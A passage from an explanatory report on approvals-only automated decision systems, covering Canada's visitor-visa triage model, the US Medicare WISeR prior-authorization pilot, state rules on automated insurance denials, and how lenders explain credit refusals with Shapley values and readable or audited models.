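4. An officer checks the admissibility of every applicant and makes the final decision.

The model learned its rules from about three years of past decisions. *Fair Process* (Tao, 2025), a law thesis that draws on released government records, reports that the model for China used 5 rules to identify Tier 1 and 159 to separate Tiers 2 and 3. IRCC set a 99 percent approval rate as the standard for Tier 1 and built Tier 3 around a refusal rate of 40 percent. The model therefore identifies likely refusals as well as likely approvals, although it cannot refuse anyone.

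IRCC's model is a decision tree of if-then rules, so it isn't opaque in the sense used for lending. IRCC staff told Nalbandian that a black-box model had performed only slightly better. The National Research Council, a government body that reviewed the method in 2018, suggested trying more complex models, including neural networks. According to *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. But applicants, unlike staff, cannot read the rules, because the department does not publish them. It says that publishing them would help fraudsters.

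IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists nine tools that automatically approve all or part of an application, four of which use rules derived from data. Two of the others, for electronic travel authorizations and for Ukrainians fleeing the war, can approve some applications completely. IRCC also has a machine learning tool that finds patterns of fraud, which staff use to choose applications for further verification. That tool doesn't refuse anyone either, but it can lead to extra scrutiny, which isn't a favorable decision.

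### How well the Canadian approvals have worked

Each day, IRCC sends 10 percent of Tier 1 applications to officers without telling them that the model has approved these files. Nalbandian reports that the officers agreed with the model 99 percent of the time up to February 2020. This check gives results much sooner than loan defaults do. But it measures agreement with officers, who may share the model's mistakes because the model learned from their decisions. IRCC also tracks misconduct by visitors after they arrive, which could reveal some of the mistakes that officers and the model share.

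The other 90 percent of Tier 1 files get less scrutiny. IRCC says an officer can overturn the model's approval while checking admissibility. Nalbandian found that officers were told not to revisit eligibility unless they came across information that affected it, and warns that this encourages complacency.

Automation makes one step of the process much faster. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the system assesses the eligibility of simple files 87 percent faster. Applicants still wait for the admissibility check, so their total wait may fall by much less. The department spent about $15 million on advanced analytics over five years. In a different program, for spouses already in Canada, Tao reads a 2023 report by the Auditor General as showing only a minor difference in processing times between automated and manual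 cases.

Canada requires departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that scores an automated system's risks from level 1 to level 4. IRCC's visitor-visa system scored level 2, which means moderate and reversible effects. Das and colleagues point out that the assessment describes the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system automates only positive decisions. Only nine of the questionnaire's 65 risk questions ask for a written explanation.

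That reasoning leaves out what happens to people who do not get an automatic approval. Das and colleagues analyzed Reddit posts by applicants, who described waits of many months and refusals that disrupted weddings, job offers and family visits. One applicant had tried to bring their parents to Canada to help after a birth. The posts show that waiting can cause serious harm even when no machine has refused an application. However, Reddit users are not a representative sample, and the posts do not establish that the triage system caused any particular delay.

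### What happens to the files that remain

Automatically approving easy applications leaves a pool in which a higher share merit refusal, as it does in lending. Suppose officers working alone would refuse 1,500 of 10,000 visa applications, or 15 percent. The model approves 5,000, including 50 that officers would have refused. Officers then refuse 1,450 of the remaining 5,000, or 29 percent, without becoming any stricter. A rise in the refusal rate among manually reviewed files is therefore not evidence that the software has biased anyone.

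The harder problem is that officers may become stricter if they know the model has not approved a file, because they may take this as a warning. That inference has some basis, since 29 percent is nearly twice 15 percent. But the model used much of the same information that the officer will read. If it withheld approval because the applicant had never traveled abroad, an officer who counts both the lack of travel and the lack of automatic approval against the applicant is counting one fact twice.

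A model that can only approve applications could still cause refusals in this way. If the officers in the example wrongly refused an extra 2 percent of the 5,000 remaining applicants for this reason, 100 people would lose a visa they would otherwise have received. Each file would show a refusal by an officer, whose stated reasons would probably not mention the software.

IRCC tries to prevent this by not showing officers the triage rules or the model's analysis. Tao observes that officers can often work out the result anyway, because they would not normally assess the eligibility of a Tier 1 file. The blind checks disguise the result only slightly. In the example, 500 of the 5,000 approved files would go to officers along with the 5,000 unapproved ones, so an officer assessing eligibility could be about 91 percent sure that the model had not approved the file. If IRCC sent half the approved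 files instead, that figure would fall to 67 percent, but officers would have to assess 7,500 files and the department would lose half its savings.

IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, states that the department also trains officers not to refuse a file just because it wasn't automatically approved. This training may help, but the note gives no evidence of its effect.

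The indirect evidence on whether officers are swayed is mixed. In the blind checks, officers approved 99 percent of the Tier 1 files even though these arrived among harder cases. This suggests that the surrounding files did not lead officers to refuse obviously strong applications, but it is little evidence about borderline ones, where a hint would matter most.

Immigration lawyers are more worried. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed told New Canadian Media, in *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, that officers look for reasons to refuse once a file is flagged as high risk. She also cited internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each application, which would give them more reason to rely on a flag. However, her view is a professional opinion, and she has seen risk indicators mentioned in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases.

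Officers' workloads may once have pushed them toward approving applications instead. A researcher who had interviewed many visa officers argued in Canadian Government Executive in 2016 that refusing an application took more work than approving it. IRCC has since introduced Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that lets officers view many applications together and generate standard refusal notes. If refusing has become easier, officers now have less incentive to approve.

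IRCC could test for the effect by giving officers some batches of applications that the model had not filtered, then comparing their decisions on the harder files in those batches with their decisions on similar files in the usual pile. If they refused files in the usual pile more often, the filtering would be the likely cause. No such test appears to have been published.

### What refused visa applicants learn

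A refused applicant receives a letter, often based on a template. Das and colleagues quote a case in which an officer refused a transit visa for a layover of about four hours because the traveler's finances were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". The traveler had reported having $1,500 for the stay, and a friend asked on Reddit whether that was too little.

In July 2025, IRCC began sending officers' decision notes with refusal letters as a pilot. Tao reports that these notes leave out how software processed the file. Applicants can ask for reconsideration or go to the Federal Court, but a lawyer interviewed by New Canadian Media said they have no formal way to challenge the triage result itself.

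Canadian courts have not stopped the practice. The Federal Court held in *Luk v. Canada* in 2024 that using algorithms or AI to process applications is not in itself unfair, according to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*. As of August 2025, Tao found no published Canadian judgment that used the term "automation bias", the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. A court that reviews only the officer's stated reasons is unlikely to detect this bias.

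### State limits on automated denials of care

US health insurers often require prior authorization, which means that a doctor must get the insurer's agreement before a treatment if the insurer is to pay for it. Several states now let insurers automate approvals but restrict automated denials, in different ways:

- **California**, since January 2025, has reserved decisions to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity for a licensed physician or another qualified health professional.
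- **Nebraska** prohibits insurers from using an AI algorithm as the sole basis for such a decision.
- **Texas** goes further and prohibits reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly".

A sole-basis rule allows a clinician to read the software's negative recommendation and agree with it. The Texas wording makes that much riskier for an insurer. Even in Texas, software that approves the easy requests and sends the rest to a clinician without comment is probably lawful. The clinician can still guess that a request was sent on because the software did not approve it.

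Data from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government-run Medicare program, suggest that human review and appeal rights correct only some mistakes. Between 2021 and 2024, insurers refused roughly 6 to 8 percent of prior authorization requests each year. Patients and doctors appealed only about one refusal in ten, but more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. People presumably appeal their strongest cases, so the high success rate doesn't mean that 80 percent of all refusals were wrong. The figures also include decisions made both with and without AI, and don't separate the two.

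### The Medicare pilot

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year pilot in six states called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR). It covers treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or abuse, such as skin substitutes and some nerve stimulators. Before then, Original Medicare, the government-run program, required prior authorization for very few services.

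CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* explains how prior authorization works. A doctor sends the request to a private technology company, which compares it with Medicare's published coverage criteria. CMS wants the companies to approve requests automatically wherever possible, usually within 72 hours, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial. The doctor can resubmit a denied request any number of times and can ask to discuss it with another clinician. A doctor who skips prior authorization faces a review before Medicare pays the claim.

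Requiring a clinician for every denial does not oblige a company to approve anything automatically, so a company could set its software strictly enough to send almost every request to a clinician. How companies are paid affects that choice. They receive a share of the savings from care that Medicare does not pay for, which rewards denials, but they also bear the cost of every review and resubmission, which rewards quick approvals. CMS audits their decisions and can cut a company's pay for inaccurate ones or remove it from the pilot.

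A company also loses its payment if a denial is overturned on appeal. But DLA Piper (2026) notes that an appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment and submitted a claim. If the patient gives up on the treatment after a denial, there is no claim to appeal, and audits are the main protection against a wrong denial.

Early results from Texas suggest that many initial denials were wrong or rested on incomplete paperwork. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that about 62 percent of requests were approved at first and 84 percent after a physician reviewed the initial denials. About 22 of every 38 requests initially denied were later approved, so a clinician who treated a first denial as a strong warning would have been wrong more often than not. The figures cover a short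 period in one state and do not include the number of initial approvals that were automatic.

*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that, in letters from the pilot's first three months, CMS confronted four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that campaigns against the pilot's use of AI, obtained the letters by suing CMS. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of harm to patients, based on about 1,000 pages of other records from the same lawsuit.

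Patients also received less of the targeted care. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes a study by Neprash and Barnett that compared the six states with others during the pilot's first six months. Epidural steroid injections fell by about 15 percent and other targeted services by about 20 percent, while untargeted services did not change significantly. The data included patients who were not on Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

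This could be a success, since the pilot is meant to reduce care that does little good. The study's totals do not distinguish useless treatments from needed ones, or denied requests from ones doctors never made because of the paperwork. They also cannot separate the effect of AI from that of prior authorization, which would probably have reduced treatment even if people had reviewed every request.

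### Where the comparison with lending fails

| | Second-look lending | Canadian visitor visas | WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened before? | The lender refused these applicants | An officer assessed every application | Medicare usually required no advance approval |
| What can the software do alone? | Approve a rejected applicant | Approve eligibility | Approve coverage |
| Who handles the rest? | Usually nobody, so the refusal stands | An officer | A clinician |
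| What must a refusal be based on? | Specific factors the lender considered | Immigration law, applied by an officer using unpublished triage | Published coverage criteria |
| Who bears a wrong approval? | The borrower and whoever funds the loan | Mainly the Canadian public | The patient and taxpayers |

The first row matters most for the claim that an approvals-only model makes nobody worse off. WISeR patients could previously get the same treatments without asking Medicare first, so automatic approvals only reduce the burden of a new requirement, whereas second-look applicants had already been refused. Canadian applicants fall in between, because they always needed an officer's approval, but those who aren't approved automatically may now face a more suspicious officer.

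Who is harmed by a wrong approval also depends on the type of decision. A visitor who should not have received a visa usually benefits from the mistake, and any harm falls on others. An unnecessary operation can injure the patient, much as an unaffordable loan can hurt the borrower. But borrowers normally have no adviser equivalent to the patient's doctor, who is supposed to judge whether the treatment will help.

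The two decisions also happen in the opposite order. The lender's explainable model finishes before the opaque model starts, so the opaque model's result cannot influence it. In Canada, the software runs first and an officer then assesses the application. An officer who has guessed the triage result cannot reassess the application as if they did not know it, whereas a lender can rerun its explainable model on the same file and get the same score and reasons.

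A lender would face the Canadian problem if it asked a loan officer to review applicants who failed its second-look model. In the running example, the officer would receive 1,740 applicants who had already failed twice. The lender could reduce the risk by having the officer decide before the second-look model runs, but the officer would then have to review all 2,600 rejected applicants.

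## Does a lender need an unexplainable model at all?

A lender may not need an opaque model to find good borrowers among the people it has rejected. The approvals-only design makes most sense if the most accurate model is also one the lender cannot explain. This is not always the case, because some machine learning models are readable and some tools explain complex models fairly reliably. But an explanation can pass one test of accuracy and fail another, and how much accuracy a lender loses by choosing a readable model depends on which models are compared.

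### Readable, constrained and explained models

A person can follow the calculation inside a readable model. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, a review whose contributors included employees of companies that sell modeling tools, gives several examples. Business and legal staff could probably read a short list of if-then rules or a small decision tree. An explainable boosting machine is harder to read, but it mostly adds up a separate curve for each factor, so the lender can see what each factor contributed.

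A lender can also put constraints on a complex model, for example by limiting how many inputs it can combine. A monotonic constraint makes reasons easier to word by requiring an increase in a factor always to push the estimated risk in the same direction. In an example from FinRegLab, a model without this constraint treats both very low and very high use of credit as risky. The reason "Credit usage too high" would be false for an applicant who lost points for using too little. The constraint prevents this mistake, but it can make the model less accurate if both extremes really are risky.

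The remaining option is to leave the model as it is and calculate post hoc explanations. This doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, but the lender has to check that the explanations are right. Most lenders combine constraints with post hoc tools.

Conventional models are not perfectly transparent either. FinRegLab describes developers who have four similar measures of an applicant's card limits and put two of them in a logistic regression. They can state the weight on each, but may not know what risk the two measures capture or why they worked better than the other two.

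### How Shapley values turn a refusal into reasons

Shapley values, the basis of many post hoc tools, divide the difference between two scores among the factors that produced it. Suppose a model gives an applicant an 18 percent chance of default, and the lender approves people at 10 percent or below. The lender compares the applicant with an approved borrower at 3 percent. Unlike that borrower, the applicant has missed payments, high card balances and a short credit history. The lender gives the borrower's record each combination of these characteristics and reruns the model:

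| Characteristics taken from the applicant | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Missed payments | 9% |
| High balances | 5% |
| Short history | 4% |
| Missed payments and high balances | 11% |
| Missed payments and short history | 10% |
| High balances and short history | 12% |
| All three | 18% |

High balances add 2 percentage points on their own and a short history adds 1, but together they add 9. The amount that each factor adds therefore depends on which factors are already there. The Shapley method averages over every possible order:

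| Order in which the factors are added | Missed payments | High balances | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, balances, history | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Payments, history, balances | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Balances, payments, history | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Balances, history, payments | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| History, payments, balances | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| History, balances, payments | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **6** | **5** | **4** |

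The averages add up to the 15-point difference, and the lender would list missed payments first, then balances, then history. For n factors, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the model's output when the factors in S have the applicant's values, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out factor i.

Twenty factors have more than a million combinations, so software uses shortcuts that suit particular kinds of model. FinRegLab reports that lenders often use one method for models built from decision trees and another, Integrated Gradients, for neural networks.

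Lenders also have to decide which inputs to group. In FinRegLab's example, the four largest Shapley values all belong to measures of recent missed card payments (0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15). Without grouping, a notice with four reasons would give much the same reason four times. If the lender adds these values together, missed payments become one reason worth 0.7, and the notice can also list high credit use, large unsecured balances and a recent bankruptcy.

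### How the comparison group changes the reasons

The lender could also compare the same applicant with a different approved borrower, who has missed payments too but has low balances and a long history. This borrower is at 9 percent in the table. Missed payments now contribute nothing, because both people have them, while balances still contribute 5 points and history 4. The leading reason changes from missed payments to high balances, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed.

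Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured this effect on simulated credit files. They compared each refused applicant first with a broad sample of people who had barely passed, then with the people who had barely passed and whom the model's trees sorted most like the applicant. The leading reason changed for 32 percent of applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, which they knew because they had created the data, changed it for only about 7 percent.

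In their most detailed example, which they chose because the change was unusually large, an applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of their credit limits. The broad comparison group also used 53 percent on average, so delinquency was by far the largest reason. Everyone in the more similar group had missed payments, but they used only 27 percent on average, so credit use became the largest reason.

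One benchmark that Regulation B's commentary suggests is applicants who just passed. Both groups had, so the commentary does not clearly favor either. FinRegLab finds that lenders also use different benchmarks. Where software compares applicants with a random sample, many lenders override it and use approved applicants instead. Others use all applicants, or measure how far someone fell below the highest possible score.

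Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval cutoff, because a notice should help applicants understand where they fell short of qualifying. They examined a procedure from Wells Fargo researchers, who allow such a reference but illustrate the procedure with a much stronger applicant, at the favorable 75th percentile on every factor. A lender using a reference near the cutoff would still have a choice, since both groups in the simulation were close to it.

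### Testing whether the reasons are accurate

A lender can test a reason by removing it and seeing how far the estimated risk falls. In the worked example, correcting the balances lowers the applicant's risk by 8 points, to 10 percent, which is enough for approval. Correcting the missed payments lowers it by only 6 points. By this test, a lender that could give only one reason in its notice should cite balances.

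Another test is to keep only the stated reason and see how much of the risk remains. Missed payments alone produce a risk of 9 percent and balances alone produce 5 percent, so missed payments are the better explanation by this test. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A vendor's claim that its explanations are "accurate" therefore means little unless the vendor also describes the test.

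FinRegLab and two Stanford economists, Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, ran the most relevant public comparison of explanation tools. The vendors included H2O.ai, Fiddler and Zest AI, according to FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). The team tested tools from seven companies along with three open-source methods, which Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, identify as:

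- SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values
- LIME, which builds a simple model that imitates the complex one for applicants similar to the person in question
- permutation importance, which shuffles one factor's values among applicants and measures how much worse the model predicts.

As FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) explains, the team built four credit card models for the main tests. They ranged from a logistic regression with just over 40 inputs to a neural network with several hundred. Nobody had a complete, correct explanation of the complex models to compare the tools against, so the researchers measured two things indirectly:

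- **Fidelity** is whether a tool identifies the factors that matter to a prediction. The researchers changed the factors that a tool had named and checked whether the model's prediction moved more than when they changed random factors, or factors closely correlated with the named ones.
- **Consistency** is whether different tools name the same factors when applied to the same model.

Some tools passed the fidelity test and others failed. Changing the factors identified by the best tools affected the prediction more than changing the alternatives did. With the worst tools, changing the identified factors sometimes had a smaller effect or moved the prediction in an unexpected direction. The gap between good and bad tools was usually widest on complex models, where a lender most needs the help. Many tools based on SHAP did well, but some did not, so a lender cannot assume a tool is reliable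 because it uses SHAP.

The high-fidelity tools agreed with each other more than the low-fidelity ones did, though they still differed on complex models. Agreement improved substantially when the researchers grouped related inputs, such as 30-, 60- and 90-day delinquencies. Grouping may make notices more consistent, but groups that are too broad can hide the actual reason.

These results show that reliable tools exist, but not that any particular tool is accurate enough for a notice. Regulation B sets no numerical standard for accuracy, and a tool that does better than choosing factors at random can still be wrong about many applicants.

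Some companies used to build a simpler "proxy" model that predicted the complex model's results, then took the reasons they gave applicants from the proxy. FinRegLab wrote in 2026 that proxies cannot accurately measure how much each factor matters in the original model and "should not be used for generating adverse action notices". For example, a proxy could match nearly all of a model's decisions by using income where the model uses account balances, and every notice that cited income would then be wrong. LIME also relies on a simpler substitute model, although it builds one for each applicant, so lenders should be cautious about using it for notices too.

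Before using a tool, a lender can run a test that FinRegLab describes. The lender replaces the factors behind a stated reason with those of a randomly chosen strong applicant, reruns the model, and checks that the predicted risk falls. It then repeats this for reasons left off the notice, to see whether any of them would have lowered the risk more.

Reasons can also change when a lender updates or replaces its model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared variable rankings across models trained on credit card data from Taiwan. The strongest and weakest variables kept similar ranks, but those in the middle often moved. If the same is true of individual notices, the third and fourth reasons will be less stable than the first. The explanations could still be correct, since two models can predict equally well while relying on different variables. But an applicant who spends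 six months addressing the third reason may find that the next version of the model gives it little weight.

### How much accuracy does a readable model lose?

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, compared a simple model with a complex one on the same set of about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The simple model was a linear regression on five variables. The complex model used XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, on 518 variables. Its mean squared error (the average squared difference between its predictions and what happened) was 0.0934, about 15 percent lower than the simple model's 0.1103.

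This probably overstates what a lender gives up by using a readable model, because the simple model lacked 513 of the variables and also couldn't combine variables in complicated ways. A modern readable model could use many more variables. A fairer test would give a readable model and an opaque one the same data and the same development effort.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin expects the gap to be small in such a test. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* summarizes her view that opaque models are probably no more accurate than readable ones on structured tables of data, the kind most lenders use. Canada's immigration department likewise found little to gain from an opaque model for sorting visa applications. However, Blattner, Stark and colleagues report that the more complex models in the FinRegLab project generally predicted better and had smaller disparities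 between groups.

For a second look, the lender needs to know the gap between readable and opaque models among rejected applicants. For these applicants, the data may matter more than the type of model. The bank-account model in the earlier example chose much safer borrowers than the credit-file model, so a readable model with bank records could easily beat an opaque one without them.

### Audits or readable models?

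Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use readable models from the start. Blattner and colleagues argue that it can be better to allow complex models and audit them. In their theory, a lender and a regulator want somewhat different things from a model, and the regulator can see only a short summary of how it works. The regulator can either restrict the lender to a model simple enough for the regulator to understand fully, or allow a complex one if its summary looks right.

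Let f be the model the lender would prefer and f\* the one the regulator would prefer. When the two disagree about what the model should predict, the audit works better for the regulator if

min E[(f − f\* − x₁′β)²] < min E[(f\* − x₂′β)²]

Here x₁ contains the variables in the summary, x₂ contains those the simple model may use, and β is the set of weights that minimizes the error in each case. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary misses. The right side is what the regulator loses by forcing its preferred model into a simple form. Audits are therefore better when the disagreement is easier to describe than the regulator's preferred model.

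The summary has to cover the right variables. Blattner and colleagues tested this with a regulator who wanted smaller racial and ethnic gaps in approvals. A general audit summarized the model using the five variables that best predicted repayment, while a targeted audit used the five most closely related to group membership.

| Lender's model | Approval gap between majority and minority applicants | Mean squared error |
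|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.5 points | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.9 points | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted audit | About 0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, five variables | 1.8 points | 0.1103 |

The targeted audit beat the simple model on both measures, but it lost more than half of the complex model's advantage in accuracy. A readable model better than the simple one could therefore beat the audit.

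Another test by Blattner and colleagues is closer to a second look. They assumed that 50,000 people recently rejected by card companies would all default in a downturn and all repay in good times, and that the regulator cared only about the downturn. With a targeted audit, the complex model's error in the downturn was 0.156, compared with 0.196 for the simple model the lender would have chosen. In good times, the audited model did worse, at 0.125 compared with 0.104. They conclude that both the lender and the regulator prefer the audited model, but these figures suggest that a lender that expected mostly good times might not.

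An audit also finds only the problems it targets. A regulator looking for racial gaps might not notice that a model gives people higher scores for having a faulty data feed, whereas someone reading a simple model might. An audit of a whole model also does not produce reasons for any one applicant, so it cannot replace the notices. The case for readable models over audits is therefore stronger if regulators don't know in advance which problems to look for, or if individuals need answers.

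### What this means for a model that only approves

A regulator worried about wrong approvals could target an audit at them. Suppose the lender profits from second-look loans up to a 20 percent risk of default, but the regulator objects to anything above 10 percent. They disagree only about the cutoff, which is far easier to describe than the model, so under the theory, an audit is preferable to a ban on complex models. An audit would work less well if the lender's profits came from a group that is harder to describe, such as borrowers who pay a lot of interest and fees before they default.

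Post hoc explanations may also be good enough for overseeing approvals even when they are not good enough for notices. A tool that is right about most of the 860 second-look borrowers can reveal when the model relies heavily on one doubtful input, but it would give many refused applicants a wrong reason. This is the best argument for limiting an opaque model to approvals, though it is weaker if the lender must also explain the second model's part in the 1,740 refusals.

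A readable model would avoid that problem, and it could be worth using even if it were less accurate than the opaque one. Suppose a readable model with bank account data approves 58 percent of the repayers and 12 percent of the defaulters in the rejected pool, while the opaque model approves 60 and 10 percent. If the lender instead ran the readable model on all 10,000 applicants, it would approve 6,950 repayers and 530 defaulters. The lender earns $100 on each repaid loan, or $225 if the loan came from a second look, and loses $900 on each default.

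| System | Good loans | Bad loans | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary model, then opaque second look | 7,520 | 740 | $176,000 |
| Primary model, then readable second look | 7,496 | 768 | $145,400 |
| Readable model for everyone | 6,950 | 530 | $218,000 |

The lender earns $30,600 less with the readable model as a second look than with the opaque one, so even a small loss of accuracy can be expensive when choosing among risky applicants. But the lender can explain the readable model's refusals, so the lender has less reason to use it only for approvals. Using it for all applicants earns $42,000 more than the opaque second look, because it also rejects some applicants whom the primary model would have approved and who would have defaulted.

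Applicants who would repay might prefer either second look to having the lender use the readable model for everyone. That approach refuses 1,050 of them, while the opaque second look refuses 480. The readable second look refuses 504, only 24 more than the opaque one, and the lender could give all 504 accurate reasons from both models.
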